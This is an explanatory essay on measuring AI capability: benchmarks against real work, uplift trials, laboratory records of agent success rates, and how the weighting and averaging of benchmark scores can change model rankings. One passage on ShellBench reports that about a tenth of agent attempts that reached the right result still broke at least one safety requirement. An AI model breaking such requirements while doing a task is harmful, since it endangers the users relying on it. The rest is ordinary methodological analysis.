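A system can be cheap and reliable on a test and still be little help at work, because the test may leave out the hardest parts of the job. Timothy Lee notes in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that most AI benchmarks, like METR's, consist of self-contained tasks that are easy to check. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calls this a selection bias because benchmarks leave out messy tasks. He concludes that results from actual work should count most.

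METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) supports the first part of this argument. AI agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, as it is in rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws. They did much worse at strategic judgement and at predicting what an adversary would do. A benchmark made up only of easily verified projects could be accurate and still be a poor guide to these other skills.

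Real work is not necessarily a better measure, because it makes models harder to compare. Evaluators can give two models the same test, but at work the models usually get different tasks, from different people, with different amounts of help.

### Tests made from paid work

One compromise is to build a test from real work tasks. For GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The AI system gets the instructions and files, and experts from the same occupation compare its work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 less than three months later.

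The Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. On average, the freelancers took about 29 hours and earned about $630 per project. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

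The first results from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out about a month apart, and both tests use work that people are paid to do. GDPval's tasks are shorter, and most require documents, slides or spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects with video, sound or three-dimensional models, and one corrupted file can ruin a project. Real work therefore varies at least as much as benchmarks do, and anyone judging AI by it still has to choose which work to use. Both sets of results are also too old to show what the systems of late 2026 can do.

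ShellBench is more recent and covers everyday errands. Its developers used more than 10 million anonymized interactions with AI agents to create multi-step tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. In one task, agents failed to allow for a child's school pickup in 79.5% of attempts. About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement.

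Scores on realistic tasks still depend on the harness the model runs in. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code.

Evaluators can also keep an existing test and change who judges the answers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a study in which four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. A passing score therefore overstated how much usable work the agents did. However, the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again.

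### Whether people get more done

Uplift is the change in people's output or speed when they work with AI. The best way to measure it is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI or which tasks people may use it for.

In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

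The result applied to AI tools that are long out of date, and to programmers who already knew their projects well. METR's second trial, in late 2025, suggested that AI saved time instead. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR then decided to change the design because the tasks in the trial were no longer a fair sample. Some programmers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 80% on three of them and make no difference on the rest. The true saving is 24%, but if the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

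Programmers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three agents finish three tasks in the same hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes. Trials like these therefore get harder to run as AI gets more useful.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

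The two answers can both be right. Suppose a researcher does 40 hours of useful work a week without AI. With AI, she does the same work in 30 hours and spends the other 10 building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 70 hours by hand. In 40 hours she has done work that would have taken 110 hours without AI, so she is 2.75 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only as valuable as two hours of her usual work, the value of her week's work has risen by 5%.

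Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, though they may be overcorrecting or doing different work. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could examine public results from two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

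Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. But they gave all three answers in the same survey, so the rise from 2025 to 2026 depends on how well they remembered the year before. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match what they later report.

### What the laboratories record

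AI companies can observe what their staff ask AI agents to do and how it turns out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, was the first detailed record of this kind. OpenAI used an AI classifier on researchers' coding-agent sessions to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours needed someone to step in at least once.

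In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail often on shorter tasks, because the definition doesn't require it to work independently or achieve a particular success rate.

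The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Naam notes that OpenAI had changed its method since the September edition, so the figures from the two editions do not form one series.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. The rates below come from OpenAI and two news reports on its data, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

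| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

An overall success rate can therefore change even if the agents don't. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are code for running models, agents with these success rates will succeed 52% of the time. The rate falls to 36% if researchers switch to 80% code and rises to 68% if they switch to 80% monitoring.

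People often argue that such records understate progress because users hand over harder tasks as models improve, and OpenAI did find that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The records can also overstate progress. Technical help and monitoring were among the uses that grew notably between January and August, and agents are especially good at both. Researchers may also have learned which jobs to keep for themselves. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

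The classifier adds more uncertainty. OpenAI's September chart left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If a fifth of all tasks were unclear, agents with a reported success rate of 46% could have succeeded on anywhere from 37% to 57% of all tasks. Outsiders can't check the classifications, and OpenAI chose what to publish.

OpenAI's other figures mostly measure how much its researchers use and value agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. A survey asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its members. These answers are hypothetical, and heavy use can include a lot of wasted work. Still, researchers probably wouldn't value the agents so highly if they were mostly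 a nuisance.

OpenAI also asked who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. This is weak evidence, since people may misremember who had an idea or want the credit themselves. But it covers where ideas come from, which a success rate for delegated tasks can easily miss.

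### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Using the laboratories' records, Naam estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The horizons he infers from the ECI are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He has no comparable figure for Anthropic, which has not released such detailed data.

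OpenAI's two main figures for each month allow a rough check of his result. The calculation below treats a 2-to-4-hour task as taking 2.8 hours and a 4-to-8-hour task as taking 5.7, then draws METR's type of curve through the two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
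| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, though partly by luck. A curve through two points is a poor guide to much shorter tasks, and Naam's figure includes an adjustment that this calculation leaves out.

The table also supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown slowly. But the calculated 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, close to the doubling time of about four months on METR's tasks. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record on METR's chart at 50% success but not at 80%. Naam's conclusion about the pace of progress therefore depends heavily on his choice of the 80% horizon.

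His adjustment raises OpenAI's horizon to allow for failures that may not be the model's fault, such as those caused by ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and broken tools. This assumes that he can estimate how common such failures are. If 20% of the tasks were impossible for these reasons, agents would have succeeded on 57.5% and 43.75% of the remaining tasks in the two groups, and the calculated 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. If 30% were impossible, it would rise to 77 minutes. Naam is right that a large gap would remain, since 9 hours is seven times as long as 77 minutes, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

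People can also disagree about how much adjustment is fair. A good employee who gets an ambiguous request asks what it means. If the agent could have asked and didn't, the failure is partly its fault, and adjusting for it removes some of the messiness that judging by real work is supposed to capture.

The comparison also relies on two different measures of human time. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take a person. If the classifier's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, and such a researcher is ten times as fast as METR's testers, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about 3-fold. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this difference to explain, but the difference could explain most of the gap, though not all of it.

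Naam also infers horizons from the ECI using a rule of thumb that may fail for the newest models, in which case part of the gap comes from the rule. His comparison is therefore good evidence that nobody should expect an agent to finish a 9-hour research task four times out of five, but weaker evidence that progress is much slower in real work than on tests.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update tried to test some of the missing work by having models design AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. No model produced a useful evaluation, and models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

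Designing an evaluation is real work for METR, and its staff are well placed to say whether they would use one. But "useful" is a high threshold, so models could improve a lot while the result stays at zero. Their proposals could go from hopeless to needing a day of fixes, for example. METR could learn more by mixing the models' proposals with some from junior staff and having reviewers rank them all without knowing who wrote which. If reviewers also rejected most of the human proposals, a result of zero would be weaker evidence against the models.

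Scoring arguments has a different problem, because there is no answer key. Evaluators have to treat some people's judgements as correct, and a model that disagrees with those people loses points even if it has noticed something they missed. The test works best on arguments that nearly all experts agree are good or bad, but these may take the least judgement to score. In both tasks, a low score could also mean that the model did not know what the experts value. A few examples of their past decisions might help, but they would do little for a model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

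Infobae reports similar complaints from researchers inside OpenAI, who thought agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas deserve attention. One of them had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. Taste matters because failed ideas take time. The Decoder notes that leading human contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest METR used to compare the cost of people and agents, spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. An agent that tests ideas quickly but chooses them badly could run many more experiments without making much more progress.

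### Revenue and productivity

Revenue is less like a test than any of these measures. Its advantages are that customers are spending their own money and developers can't raise it by training a model on test answers. It also covers every use people pay for, including those nobody has thought to test.

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and both can change for reasons unrelated to what AI systems can do. Suppose a company sells a million AI tasks a month at $1 each. If competition then cuts the price 13-fold and customers buy ten times as many tasks, revenue falls by 23% even though customers get ten times as much work done. Revenue can also rise because the company hires more salespeople, or because firms finally start using models that have been available for a year. Revenue is therefore better evidence of demand for one company's products than of how good AI systems are.

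Productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, is closer to what most people hope AI will improve, but it is slow to respond. If AI halves the time for a task that takes up 5% of a firm's working hours, total hours fall by only 2.5%, and a bad quarter or a new product could easily hide that. Firms may also have to reorganize before they save anything, since faster programming helps little if each change still waits a week for approval. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity over three years, which is good evidence that large gains were not yet common. It is weak evidence of what the newest models can do, because many firms were hardly using AI and the three years included much weaker models.

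### How to find out whether test gains carry over

The main weakness of work records is that the tasks change along with the models. A company could fix this by drawing a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including those they chose to do themselves, and saving each project as it was before the work began. It could give the same tasks to models from several dates. The people who set the tasks would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. The company would need to keep the tasks out of training data and add a new sample every few months to check that the old one still resembled current work.

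Comparing these results with the same models' benchmark scores would separate AI's current ability from its rate of improvement, which Naam's comparison mixes. If success on the saved tasks rises as fast as benchmark scores predict but from a lower level, benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do today but are a good guide to how fast it is improving. If success rises more slowly, the error in forecasts based on benchmarks will grow each year. The company should report both 50% and 80% success, since OpenAI's data suggest that the two thresholds could lead to different answers.

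Saved tasks can't show how people and AI work together, so the experiment would need a second part. The company could randomly assign some teams the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, then have managers judge the value of each team's work after several months. Programmers who refuse to work without AI might accept an older model. Comparing whole teams would also avoid the need to work out how long each task took when several agents were running at once.

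## When the choice of weights changes the result

Most published rankings of AI systems combine several measures. Whoever builds one has to decide which measures to include, how to put them on a common scale, and how much each should count. These decisions matter little when all the measures put the systems in nearly the same order, but otherwise they can determine which system comes first. It therefore helps to know how many separate abilities the tests measure.

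### How many abilities the tests measure

Factor analysis estimates this from correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise in perfect step, 0 means that they show no such pattern, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. The simplest version of the method assumes:

score on a test = λg + e

Here g is an ability that all the tests share, λ (the loading) is how strongly a test depends on g, and e is whatever is specific to that test. If g and all the scores have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If two programming tests with those loadings correlate at 0.9 instead, they have something in common besides g, and the analyst may add a second factor for programming.

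Each extra factor improves the fit a little, even when it captures only noise, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. In parallel analysis, they keep a factor only if it explains more variation than nearly all the factors found in random data of the same size. Under Kaiser's rule, which is often more lenient, they keep any factor that explains more variation than a single test contributes.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews several early studies of language models, which found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.73, and found a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with model size. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a related method, principal components analysis, to predict how models would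 perform, including as agents. More recently, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that these counts depend on the stopping rule as much as on the data.

### A strong general factor, with something left over

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures on the same data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the company Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models on six benchmarks. The models are well behind today's best, but the leaderboard has question-by-question answers for thousands of them.

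The researchers specified each structure in advance and measured how well it reproduced the correlations between questions. They repeated this on many random samples of questions and checked how well each structure predicted answers they had held back.

| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-back answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
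| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six related abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus six unrelated ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One general ability plus six related ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Lower misfit is better. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts poorly, which suggests that it has partly fitted noise. The structure with six unrelated abilities predicts well but doesn't explain the correlations between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues preferred the structure with one general ability plus six unrelated ones, because it does well on both measures and is easier to interpret.

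This result partly supports both people who want a general score and people who want a profile. The general factor was strong and stable, but it did not explain everything, and one score per benchmark would not neatly capture the rest. The more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmarks' names are only a partial guide to what the questions have in common.

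Some training choices also seem to push abilities in opposite directions. Tuning a model to follow instructions was associated with a much higher score on the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. It was also associated with a lower score on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of "soft reasoning", although that estimate was much less stable. The weight an average gives each test could therefore determine whether this tuning looks like progress or a step backwards.

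Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for factors such as who had submitted them. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original. About 90% of the models in the original top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A leaderboard that separates strong models from weak ones can therefore still be a poor way to choose the best model.

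### Why two checks on the same tests can disagree

Zhu studied more recent models, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, to test whether "economic" benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Economic benchmarks imitate paid work and tool use. They made up four of the 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, and 96 model configurations had scores on all 12. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so a model can appear more than once. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data.

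The first check was a factor analysis of the leaderboard's 12 benchmarks. Every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 benchmarks, above the threshold of 1.79 set using random data. The second accounted for as much as 0.91 benchmarks, below its threshold of 1.57. By this standard, the leaderboard measures one ability, and the economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor.

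In the second check, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero, and it was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks. The three factors also gave better predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks.

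The two checks disagree because they set different thresholds. The structural check requires a second ability to stand out from noise, which is hard with only 96 configurations. The predictive check requires only that extra information reduces the errors. An ability that changes many scores by a point or two can fail the structural check and still pass the predictive one.

The leaderboard therefore probably measures more than one ability, but this doesn't show that one of them is a separate economic ability. The advantage of three factors also depends on the prediction method. It appeared with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. When one economic benchmark was hidden, the other three were always among the predictors, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test.

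The general factor looks so strong partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though this drop is within the margin of error. The general factor may therefore be more useful for tracking progress over several years than for comparing models released in the same month, which is the comparison that matters most to a buyer.

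### When the weights matter

Suppose two analysts combine the same two tests. One gives them weights of 80% and 20%, and the other does the reverse. If the scores on both tests have the same spread and the tests correlate at r, the two combined scores will correlate at:

(0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r)

Any combined score is also limited in how well it can represent both tests. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) proves that no combination with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both, and that equal weights reach this limit.

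| Correlation between the tests | Correlation between the analysts' scores | Highest correlation with both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| −0.64 | −0.24 | 0.42 |

If two tests have a correlation of 0.96, analysts who weight them differently will still produce almost the same ranking. If the correlation is −0.64, their rankings would partly contradict each other, and even the best compromise would be a poor guide to results on either test.

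The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in 1979. He argued that people who know which factors matter, and in which direction, can often predict an outcome about as well with equal weights as with carefully estimated ones. This is partly because most sensible sets of weights give similar results when the measures overlap heavily, as in the top rows of the table.

The last two rows use real correlations between the same two tests, MATH and MuSR, on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about 0.5, but among 188 mostly well-known models it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. So how much the weights matter depends on the systems being compared as well as the tests.

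Even when tests overlap heavily, first place can be fragile. Sha and Zhao measure the overlap with an effective number of tests:

effective number = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ here is the share of the total variation that one independent pattern explains. The formula gives 6 if there are six equally important, unrelated patterns, and 1 if there is a single pattern. For the six benchmarks on the leaderboard, it gives about 1.7. Yet when Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights, the leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights were close to equal, the leader changed in 12%. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

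Equal weights are also not neutral when benchmarks overlap. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96, so whatever they both measure got a third of the total weight. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place, though nine of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. When they kept only the three benchmarks that overlapped least, only five did. They concluded that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights.

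The Artificial Analysis index shows how much the choice of weights can matter for the leading systems. Its version changes around GPT-6 Astra's release lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score by five points more than Astra's. Readers therefore can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting the same number for every model.

Changing one test can produce a shift of this size. If an index averages ten tests and one model leads by 50 points on one of them, that test alone gives it a five-point lead overall. Replacing that test with one on which the models tie removes the lead. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness and publishes the individual scores beside the index, so readers can at least calculate their own average.

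### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

The combining rule matters as well as the weights. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean, which METR uses for human times, multiplies the scores and takes the root (for three scores, the cube root). The two rules can disagree about an uneven system:

| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
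| Uneven | 90, 90, 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| Even | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven system has the higher arithmetic mean because its 30-point leads on two tests add up to more than its 50-point deficit on the third. The geometric mean depends on ratios. The uneven system scores 1.5 times as much as the even one on each of the first two tests but only a sixth as much on the third, so its geometric mean is lower.

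The better rule depends on how people will use the system. The arithmetic mean is reasonable if different customers need different abilities, while the geometric mean is more accurate if every job needs all of them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies several such rules to the ability profiles that Hendrycks and colleagues drew up for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They are all versions of one formula:

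mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The smaller p is, the more a low score pulls down the result. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the system's lowest score. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

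| Combining rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over p | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 can therefore be more than halfway to AGI, about a quarter of the way there or nowhere near it, all with the same ten scores. (The arithmetic mean is 58% rather than the 57 in the profile shown earlier because Fourati used a slightly different total.)

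The 16% figure is especially fragile. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a millionth of full marks, a number that nothing in the test results supports. With a thousandth instead, the geometric mean would be about 31%, and with a billionth it would be about 8%.

The strict rules also make progress look very uneven. Fourati considers a hypothetical model that scores 30% for storing memories and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5. That jump is justified if long-term memory is a bottleneck for most work, but it greatly exaggerates the improvement if developers can largely work around the problem by giving a model its old notes.

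Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is close to the ARC-AGI-2 scores of GPT-5 versions, about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the percentages are on different scales, and a different floor or range for p would have changed how closely they match. A better test would be whether the measure predicts which systems can do jobs that need several abilities.

Geometric means also need a ratio scale, which ECI scores lack, so a geometric mean of them would have no clear meaning. Percentages can mislead too. If an analyst forgets to subtract the benefit of guessing on a multiple-choice test, a serious weakness will look mild.

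### How an also-ran can change the winner

Many rankings rescale each test's scores before averaging, so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. This stops a test with a wide range of scores from dominating the average, but it makes each system's result depend on which other systems were tested.

Suppose system A scores 80 and 40 on two tests, while system B scores 70 and 48. The plain averages are 60 for A and 59 for B. If A and B are the only systems, rescaling produces a tie, since each is best on one test and worst on the other. Now add a third system that is worse than both of them on both tests:

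| Third system's scores | A after rescaling | B after rescaling | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 39 | 1.00 and 0.11 | 0.88 and 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 69 and 0 | 1.00 and 0.83 | 0.09 and 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Adding the first newcomer puts B far ahead, and adding the second puts A far ahead, though neither newcomer could win and A's and B's scores stay the same. Each newcomer changes the range of scores, which changes how much a point counts. With the first newcomer, scores run from 0 to 80 on the first test but only from 39 to 48 on the second, so a point on the second test counts about nine times as much as a point on the first. With the second newcomer, a point on the first test counts more than four times as much as a point on the second.

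In social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes, the property that fails here is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the order of A and B to depend only on how A and B compare, not on who else is running. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have this property together with a few others that seem equally reasonable.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a benchmark has at least three tasks and uses only the order of the models on each one. No rule can produce an overall ranking for every possible set of orders and also meet these three conditions:

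- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- No single task always decides the order.
- The order of two models depends only on their order on each task.

Their example has nine tasks and ranks models by how often they beat another model on a task:

| Number of tasks | Order of the first three models | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
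| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before the new model is added, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Model 2 beats the new model on all nine tasks, while model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 moves ahead by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt count 17 wins for model 1, apparently by mistake, but the order is the same.) Yet model 1 still beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks.

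Comparing the models in pairs would not solve the problem. Model 1 beats model 2 on most tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on most tasks, and model 3 beats model 1 on most tasks, so a majority vote cannot rank them.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of systems on each task, so it does not prove that every combined score is arbitrary. Zhang and Hardt note that it does not apply to benchmarks that average scores. A plain average gives A 60 and B 59 no matter which other systems take the tests. This assumes that a point is worth the same on both tests, which may be false if one test is much harder to improve on. The rescaled average also uses scores, but its results depend on which systems took part, because their scores set the scale. Analysts can avoid this by rescaling each test between fixed reference points, such as the score from guessing and a perfect score.

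Averages can still be unstable when the tasks rank models differently. Zhang and Hardt took seven benchmarks that average scores and imagined replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order, so it works much like lowering the task's weight. They then searched for the combination of these changes that altered the overall ranking most.

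Reweighting the tasks in a benchmark could change the ranking more when models ranked differently from task to task. In the worst case, it reversed the order of 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, an older set of similar language tasks, and 54% on the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard. These cases are extreme, since the search could give a task almost no weight. But they show that adding variety to a benchmark to cover more abilities also gives the weights more influence.

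### One number or several

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* argues for describing performance with as few numbers as possible. It calls resistance to averaging "a very bad idea", because researchers are more likely to use a benchmark with a single headline score. They may not want to report eight results, and nobody can keep a dozen subtly different numbers in mind. The essay gives advice on building a benchmark that shapes research, and its argument is strong for that purpose, since a careful set of 12 scores does little good if everyone ignores it.

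However, the essay also starts from the idea that metrics drive the field of machine learning. If so, using a single average makes the choice of weights more important, because developers will have a reason to work on whatever raises the average with the least effort. Suppose an index gives equal weight to nine tests of mathematics and one of long-term memory. Raising every mathematics score by two points adds 1.8 points to the index, while raising the memory score by 15 points adds only 1.5. Developers could therefore raise the index for years without solving the memory problem.

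Reporting several scores is most justified when readers have different needs. The model that led the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 441st on MATH, so it would be a bad choice for a mathematics tutor. Zhu found that a single index captured most of the differences between models, but that the structure it missed still improved predictions. Zhu concluded that leaderboards should continue to report the benchmarks separately.

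Publishers can report both a total and the separate scores behind it. The AGI profile by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues gives ten scores as well as a total. The total attracts attention, and the ten scores let readers see the zero for long-term memory and choose different weights. Publishing the separate scores takes almost no extra work, since the publisher needs them to calculate the total.

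The center also advises against changing a benchmark often, because scores should be comparable over time. An index of current AI systems can't follow this advice completely, because its tests saturate and have to be replaced. Its publisher can score some models on both the old and new versions and publish both results together, which helps readers tell how much of a change in score comes from the models.

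### Choosing weights and checking them

Equal weights are a sensible default when the tests overlap heavily or nobody has a good reason to favor one test over another. They are easy to explain and hard to manipulate once the list of tests is fixed. Whoever uses them should first look for pairs of near-duplicate tests, and either drop one of each pair or split a single weight between the two.

Weights can also reflect a purpose. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback? (2026)* describes benchmarks that report several criteria and let users request their own weights for comparing models. A hospital might give the most weight to medical accuracy, while a game studio might prefer speed and image quality. Two users can then get different rankings from the same results without either being wrong. This works less well for measuring the progress of AI as a whole, because no single user's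 needs can determine the weights. People can also adjust their purpose until they get the result they want.

A third method is to use data to find the weights that best predict an outcome people care about, instead of debating how important each measure is. For example, an analyst could collect many models' test scores and the share of each model's code changes that project maintainers accept, then calculate the weights that predict that share most accurately.

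Fitting weights to predict an outcome requires a good measure of that outcome and many more models than tests. When two tests correlate at 0.96, it is hard to tell from the data which should get more weight, so adding a few models might shift most of the weight from one to the other. The predictions may barely change, but anyone who reads the weights as a measure of importance will be misled. The weights can also go out of date. If they were fitted to models that failed mainly at programming, they may be of little use for models that fail mainly at planning. The analyst should therefore check them on later models and compare them with equal weights, which are often hard to beat.

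Whichever method they choose, analysts can test how much it matters. The OECD's handbook on composite indicators recommends sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating an index under other reasonable choices to see which results hold. A leads by 10 points on the first test and B by 8 on the second, so A comes first if the first test has more than 44% of the weight. Reporting that threshold is more informative than reporting only that A won by 60 to 59, because a reader who cares mainly about the second test can see that B is the better choice.

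With more systems, the analyst can draw thousands of sets of weights, as Sha and Zhao did, and report how often each system leads and how far its rank moves. These percentages depend on which weights the analyst considers reasonable, so they are not the probability that a system is the best. Sha and Zhao's leader changed in 12% of trials when the weights were nearly equal and in 63% when they were extreme. The choice of tests can matter more than the weights, so for the analysis to be useful, the analyst also has to drop tests one at a time and try other ways of rescaling and combining the scores.

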